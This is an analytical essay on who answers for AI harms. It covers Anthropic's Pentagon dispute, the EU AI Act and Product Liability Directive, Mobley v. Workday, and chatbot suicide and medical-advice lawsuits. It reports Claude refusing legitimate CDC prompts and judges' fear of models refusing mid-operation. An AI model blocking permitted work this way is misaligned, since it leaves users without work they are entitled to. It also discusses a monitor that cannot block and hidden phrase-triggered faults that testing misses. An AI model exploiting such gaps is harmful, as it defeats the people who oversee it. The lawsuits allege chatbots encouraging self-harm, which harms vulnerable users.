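The reliability argument was mostly about weapons and the moral one mostly about surveillance, but they overlapped. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. Amodei had also called for "bright red lines" on both weapons and surveillance in a January essay.

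A hypothetical screening programme shows how greater accuracy can weaken one of the two arguments but not the other. Suppose an agency has a model read the messages of 250 million adults to find 1,000 people who are planning attacks. If the model catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 990 plotters and about 250,000 innocent people, so only 0.4% of its alarms are correct. If a later model still catches 99% of the plotters but wrongly flags only one innocent person in a million, it raises about 250 false alarms, and about 80% of its alarms are correct. The reliability objection is then much weaker, but the agency is still reading everyone's messages, and a government that wanted to find critics or journalists would have a much better tool for it.

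Anthropic also seems to have more authority to make the reliability argument than the moral one. A vendor usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails. It has no similar expertise in how much privacy citizens should give up for security, although it can still decline to take part.

### What Anthropic can see on military systems

The Pentagon's case for the designation relied at first on the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, made this claim in a memo on 2 March. Almost any military would have been worried if he had been right.

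Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two executives, which the government did not rebut. The executives said Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model then test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and decide whether to approve it. Once the model is running, the executives said, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would also test and approve.

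Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts either. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company sees almost nothing compared with what it sees of most customers' use through API monitoring. Lin's order describes Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce technically. If the Pentagon had agreed to the two restrictions and then ignored them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

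The government later dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge*).

The government was right that testing can miss faults in a model. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A deliberately hidden fault that appears only in response to a particular phrase would be harder still to find. But this is true of every vendor's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI. It considered Anthropic different from other vendors because it believed the company could no longer be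 trusted.

A model can also fail a military user without interference or sabotage, because it was trained to refuse certain requests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The problem seems to have been a deployment-context shift, in which safeguards meant for the public hindered people who study dangerous diseases.

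### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the law Hegseth had used did not apply to Anthropic. That law, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She noted that a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here", which suggests that he did not suspect the company of sabotage.

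The Washington case concerned a 2018 supply-chain law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by that law. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They worried about what Judge Gregory Katsas called "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The sworn evidence doesn't remove this worry, since a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

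The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws and partly because they interpreted the government's motive differently. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The posts by Trump and Hegseth on 27 February support Lin's reading, since they attack the company's politics at length, but they also complain about its terms of service.

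Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Washington designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal, but it is unclear whether it has. An earlier appeal against her temporary order in March was on hold until the Washington court ruled.

Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the Washington decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are some evidence for that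 forecast, but not much.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected leaders decide how a country fights, within limits that legislatures and courts set. Voters can remove those leaders, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors. The argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is trustworthy. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Joel Thayer, quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

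There are practical reasons for this position too. Suppose a ship has seconds to respond to a swarm of attacking drones and small crewed boats, and its defences pick their own targets. It is debatable whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and the crew can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If his account is accurate, that arrangement was poorly suited to war. A mission that combined products from five vendors might also have to satisfy five sets of rules. And people who like Anthropic's limits might object if another vendor refused to let its model help defend an ally.

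A contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. Amodei argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, software could combine millions of pieces of legally collected information into a detailed record of a person's life. The executive branch is usually the first to judge whether its own programmes are lawful, and secrecy can keep courts and voters from checking. The Pentagon's supporters could fairly reply that Congress should fix bad laws, but Congress is slow, and stricter contract terms can protect people in the meantime.

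The clause also doesn't address reliability, since a use can be legal even if nobody has shown that the model does it well. The two sides could have dealt with autonomous weapons by agreeing on tests. The Pentagon would have set the acceptable error rate, and Anthropic would have lifted its restriction once Claude met it. Elected officials would then decide how much risk to accept, and the vendor's knowledge of its model would still count. Surveillance would remain in dispute, since Anthropic's main objection to it was not about error rates.

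The Pentagon seems right that a supplier shouldn't control lawful military decisions, but that justifies choosing another supplier, not punishing the one that refuses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Thayer's complaint about embedded suppliers is also weaker here than it sounds, because the two restrictions were in Anthropic's terms from the start and it was the Pentagon that asked to change them.

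Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Under his January memorandum, any new contract for AI services, whether with OpenAI, Google or xAI, should allow any lawful use. That doesn't necessarily rule out other safeguards. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

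### Acting before or after the sale

Microsoft and Anthropic had different powers because they supplied their products differently. The Israeli unit's files were on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could switch off the service once it had evidence. Anthropic could not switch off a model on the Pentagon's systems, so almost all its influence came before delivery, when it could train the model, negotiate the contract or refuse to supply a new version. A vendor that sells into isolated networks has good reason to be strict before delivery, because it may be unable to intervene afterwards.

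An objection made in advance is easier to dismiss, though. Anthropic objected to uses that, as far as anyone has shown, had not happened, so the Pentagon could say the company was imagining abuses. Microsoft could point to a specific customer and archive. Microsoft was also disciplining a foreign military unit, while Anthropic was defying its own government, which could retaliate in ways Israel could not.

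Microsoft's terms protect civilians everywhere from mass surveillance, while the restriction Anthropic fought for protected only Americans. Anthropic's Pentagon terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, so they might well have allowed an archive of foreigners' phone calls like the one Unit 8200 reportedly built.

Both customers could turn to another supplier. The Israeli ministry reportedly planned to use another cloud, and the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI the same day. A vendor's refusal can still delay the customer, raise its costs and expose a hidden use to the public. But as long as a competitor will supply the same service, one vendor's limits mostly determine which company provides it.

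## How European and American law divide responsibility

The European Union's AI Act would have been little help in either military dispute, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies to hospitals, employers, police forces and most ministries. The Act gives companies duties before anyone is harmed, and the use the vendor has named largely determines which company has those duties. The United States has no equivalent federal law. American courts mostly deal with harm after it happens, by asking what the vendor could have foreseen and what it told the buyer.

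### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots. Others are used for sensitive tasks such as credit scoring or sorting CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, usually the vendor or an integrator. The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks, document how it works, write instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and confirm that it complies before selling it. For hiring software, the provider checks compliance itself. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when it helps make decisions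 about them.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation establish that purpose, and a customer's private plans for the system do not affect it.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a vendor may intend its hiring tool to help recruiters decide which applications to read first, but can foresee that a busy recruiter will reject everyone below the top 50 without reading their applications. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risk of such misuse and warn about it.

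The EU AI Act requires vendors to plan for foreseeable misuse only if their systems are already classed as high-risk. If a general assistant falls outside that category, its vendor doesn't have to plan for misuse in hiring, however foreseeable. Vendors of general-purpose models must separately document them, and vendors of the most powerful models must also assess large-scale risks. Neither duty involves testing how well a model ranks job applicants.

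### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems, so an employer that turns a general assistant into a tool for rejecting applicants can become the legal provider of a hiring system.

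The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A written exclusion can thus shift the duties to the customer and let the vendor withhold what the customer needs to fulfil them. The customer may still get the general documentation that vendors supply to companies building on their models, but an employer won't learn much from it about errors in ranking CVs.

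It is less clear how much a customer must do to become the provider. A company that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions and sells the result has plainly changed the model's purpose. A manager who pastes 60 CVs into a chat window hasn't altered any software, but Article 25 refers to changing the purpose and doesn't require a technical change. On that wording, a small firm could become a provider without realising it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

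### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult for a vendor to keep its assistant out of the high-risk category by never mentioning any particular use. Under paragraph 12, if a vendor presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

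A vendor also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the vendor's materials.

A vendor could object that the Commission's reading stretches "intended" to cover uses the vendor merely failed to forbid. The Act's definition refers to the use the provider has *specified*, and a vendor that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. But a vendor that advertises help with any office task has said something about hiring, which is an office task. The Commission's reading seems reasonable, but it isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines will still matter in practice because national authorities are expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

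### One assistant, three sets of documents

In this example, a logistics firm subscribes to a general assistant and uses it to rank 900 applicants for 12 warehouse supervisor jobs. The model, prompt and applicants are the same in each row of the table, and only the vendor's documents differ.

| Vendor's documents | Likely provider of the hiring system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The website offers help with "any task in your business", and nothing excludes hiring | Vendor | Hiring is a foreseeable use within a broad offer |
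| The terms forbid recruitment, but the website has a template for shortlisting candidates | Vendor | The marketing defeats the exclusion |
| The terms, website, manual and sales materials all rule out recruitment | Logistics firm | The firm has changed the system's purpose |

With the first two sets of documents, the logistics firm is a deployer and has only a deployer's duties. With the second set, it may also have broken its contract, so the vendor could end its access to the system, but the vendor would still be responsible for the system's compliance.

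With the third set, the logistics firm has to assess and document a model that it didn't train and probably can't inspect. It would be sensible to buy proper hiring software instead, or to read the applications, which would take 45 hours at three minutes each.

The Act exempts minor tasks, such as converting CVs into a standard format, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their predicted suitability almost certainly counts as profiling, so the exemption wouldn't apply here.

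The third set of documents shows a weakness in paragraph 12, which covers how a vendor presents its product but not what the vendor learns from its customers' traffic. If the vendor later found that thousands of employers were using its assistant to rank applicants, its exclusion of that use would still be consistent on paper. A vendor that knows customers widely ignore its exclusion should arguably have to enforce it or accept the provider's duties.

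Real usage policies can be harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic allow customers to use their models in hiring if a person reviews the decisions. This looks more like permission than exclusion, so it would probably bring hiring within the intended purpose under paragraph 12. A vendor worried about the Act might respond by banning this use completely. That would be safer for the vendor, but it could leave applicants less protected if employers who would have followed the review condition ignored the ban.

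### When the high-risk rules begin

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The main ones were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744 and notes that it did not defer the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which has applied since August 2026.

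The logistics firm and its vendor therefore have another year before they must comply with the high-risk rules. Other European laws already apply to them, including bans on discrimination in hiring and the data protection rules that restrict fully automated decisions with serious effects. The Act largely exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

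### The new Product Liability Directive

Authorities can fine companies under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't compensate injured people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to help them get compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones.

Liability under the directive is strict. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new rules count software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, which lawyers had disputed for years under the old rules. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares an app seller's position with a kettle manufacturer's, and adds that a maker can be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to provide security updates, as long as it controls the software.

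A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. So if an AI scribe invents an allergy and a patient is injured, the company can't avoid liability just by telling doctors to check every note, because it can foresee that some busy doctors won't. It could still argue that its product makes no more mistakes than a tired doctor typing notes, and that patients aren't entitled to expect more.

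More than one company may be liable for the same injury. A business that sells an AI product under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The model inside counts as a component, so its vendor can also be liable if a defect in the model made the product defective. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A hospital that only uses the product isn't a manufacturer, so a patient would have to sue it under ordinary negligence or medical law.

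The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If OpenAI's release of Whisper qualifies, a patient could sue the company that built a medical scribe on it but not OpenAI. It isn't obvious whether the release qualifies, because OpenAI gave Whisper away but also sells access to it.

People harmed by AI often struggle to prove what went wrong, and the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely.

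The biggest limit is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover lost money. ActuIA gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination. A rejected job applicant or a researcher who lost a grant would get nothing, and somebody arrested after a false face match could claim only if they suffered a recognised injury.

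Some countries are also late to pass the national laws the directive requires. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. Since a directive doesn't directly bind private companies, people injured there in the meantime may have to rely mainly on the old law.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence, including in discrimination cases. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI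 Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act gives victims no compensation, so it can't replace a liability law.

### Misuse, warnings and expert buyers in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it. A product can be defective because of its design, a fault in one unit, or inadequate warnings. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although some have accepted claims about an app's design.

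A manufacturer generally isn't liable for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen, but it has to consider predictable misuse. A furniture company, for example, should expect somebody to stand on a chair to change a light bulb. In many states, the injured person must also show that a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost. In a suit over an arrest based on a false face match, the parties would probably argue over whether such a design, such as one that rejects blurred images, would have prevented the arrest.

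In a failure-to-warn claim, the victim has to show that the vendor knew or should have known of a danger, that its warning was inadequate, and that a better warning would have made a difference. The last point can be difficult to prove. If O'Connell, the detective in Robert Dillon's case, disregarded his own department's written order, a vendor could argue that he would have disregarded a better label too. A general notice that an assistant can make mistakes may also not be enough if the vendor knows about a specific danger, such as invented text during silences.

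Vendors that sell to professionals can also raise the sophisticated user defence. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's Supreme Court applied it and decided that a manufacturer of air-conditioning equipment didn't have to warn a trained technician about a danger that people in his trade were expected to know. A related rule protects a supplier that sells to a knowledgeable company and reasonably relies on it to warn the people who use the product.

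How well this defence works for AI depends on what the buyer could have known. Any hospital knows that an alarm can be wrong, but before the Michigan study, few could have known how many cases Epic's sepsis model missed. A vendor shouldn't be able to rely on a buyer's general expertise when the buyer lacked the relevant fact. The defence is stronger if the vendor gave a capable hospital the model's formula, test data and a way to run a silent trial, and the hospital didn't use them.

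Product liability in America, as in Europe, usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. A hospital that wasted money on a poor alarm would have to rely on its contract, and software contracts often limit what the vendor owes.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

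American discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She reasoned that a company becomes an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether the company uses people or software to do the work.

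Judge Rita Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

She did not extend this to all software. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor is not its agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. The same goes for the company whose email service delivers the rejections.

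A general assistant falls between the spreadsheet and Workday. When it ranks the logistics firm's 900 applicants, it evaluates them, which no spreadsheet does on its own. But its vendor may not know it is being used this way, whereas Workday designed and advertised its tools for screening. A court could emphasise the assistant's function, as Lin did, and hold the vendor liable, or it could decide that a company can't become somebody's agent without knowing it. The second view seems more natural if the vendor really excluded hiring than if it offered a shortlisting template.

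Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let him pursue disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even if unintentionally. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted the guidance it had cited. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using the disparate impact theory, but that order doesn't prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's.

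The case has grown considerably since then:

- In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.
- In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive.
- In June she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct there, without the applicants first having to show that its customers were liable.
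- In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period, so a ruling against it could affect a huge number of people, though AI may have played no part in some of those rejections.

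On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the applicants permission to sue as a class and to break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's reasons. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It argues that each customer chooses whether to switch on the features and how to configure them, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says the applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

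The first argument is serious, since someone the AI never scored can't have lost a job because of it. The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds. An applicant with a 2% chance of success per application would still have a 13% chance of getting nothing from 100 applications. If a biased tool halved the chance of success to 1%, the chance of getting nothing would rise to 37%. Most applicants would notice no difference, so their accounts can't show whether the tool had an effect. Large-scale data on scores and outcomes could, but Workday says the data produced in the case do not include age.

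Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Chatbots, suicide and medical advice

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide test what a vendor owes to members of the public who use its product directly, without an expert buyer in between. The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let his mother's product liability claims continue, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

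In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The argument based on the terms seems weak. Prohibiting a use doesn't make it unforeseeable, and OpenAI had estimated that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. The family still has to prove that ChatGPT's design contributed to the death. That is hard because any popular product will have some suicidal users, and some of them will die whatever it tells them. The messages may be better evidence of causation than the records in most suicide cases,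 since they show what ChatGPT wrote and how he responded.

More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one from a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a July claim from a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

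Other plaintiffs complain about medical advice from a general assistant. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, and argue that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

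These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases. The medical claims may be easier to judge than the suicide claims, because a doctor can say whether a dosing schedule was dangerous and whether following it probably caused the injury.

### State laws and bills

States have begun to change the rules. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it. Connecticut has had a narrower rule since October. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), employers there can't use AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Both laws rule out excuses like the government's claim that ChatGPT had chosen the humanities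 grants.

Several other laws put the main duty on the employer. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell applicants and employees when they use AI. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. State auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI only when the intent is to discriminate, which is much harder to prove than a discriminatory effect.

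A law Colorado passed in 2024 required developers to use reasonable care and give deployers information about known risks, and required deployers to assess the effects of their own use. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, after companies complained about the cost.

California also has a law for companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Whether the law covers a general assistant depends on how people can use that assistant, a question similar to the one in paragraph 12.

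Two US senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue the developers. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of them may not last.

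### Should the vendor or the deployer answer?

People who want vendors to bear most of the responsibility point out that a vendor can see failures across many customers that each customer would take for bad luck, and can fix a fault once for everybody. If a model sometimes confuses drugs with similar names in medical summaries, a vendor might spend $3 million finding and fixing the problem. If 2,000 hospitals each spent $20,000 looking for it, they would spend $40 million, and none of them could fix the model.

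Vendors also earn money from every use, including uses their terms discourage. If the customer pays for all the harm, a vendor has good reason to sell as widely as possible and protect itself with a long list of exclusions. The vendor may also be the only party able to compensate victims, since a small clinic could go bankrupt before it paid for a serious injury. The customer may also be innocent, as in Lin's example of the secretly biased tool.

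The main argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it decides how the model is used. The vendor doesn't choose whether the model writes a birthday poem or rejects a job applicant, and may be unable to see which it is doing. The deployer can also require a second check, and a hospital can run a silent trial on its own patients far more cheaply than a vendor could run one for every hospital. The moral argument is that anyone who arrests a person or refuses them a job owes them a reason other than the software's suggestion.

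Liability would also change how vendors behave, sometimes for the worse. A vendor that had to pay for every misuse might refuse to serve hospitals, read much more of its customers' traffic or raise its prices. If a poet and a surgeon paid the same price per request, the poet would subsidise the surgeon's risk. Deployers might also test less if they knew the vendor would pay.

Many deployers can't do the checking that the second argument expects of them. An audit can falsely reassure even a careful employer, because a hiring tool can pass a bias test overall while systematically screening out some groups, according to Stanford research that Sellers cites. But vendors can't do all the checking either. Epic could have tested its sepsis model more honestly, but it could not have told every hospital how many alarms to expect on its wards.

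Responsibility should depend on the kind of failure. The vendor should answer for faults that recur across customers, for uses it promotes, and for dangers it knew about and didn't disclose. The deployer should answer for skipping a test only it could run, or for relying on an output beyond the limits it was given. An integrator that chose the model for a clinical product is often better placed than either to catch failures, since it can test the whole product.

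Many harms have both causes, and a victim shouldn't have to work out which company contributed what. The Product Liability Directive makes each manufacturer liable for the whole amount and lets them divide it among themselves afterwards. If a court found a scribe company 70% responsible for an injury and the vendor of its model 30%, the patient could collect everything from either company. Lawmakers could extend the idea to deployers and to harms such as discrimination.

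Contracts can undo a legal division of responsibility. A vendor can require its customers to reimburse it for any claim that arises from their use of the model. A large bank can negotiate over a clause like that, but a clinic with ten employees usually has to accept it or go without the product. If the vendor can pass the full cost of claims to the clinic, it has much less reason to fix the model.
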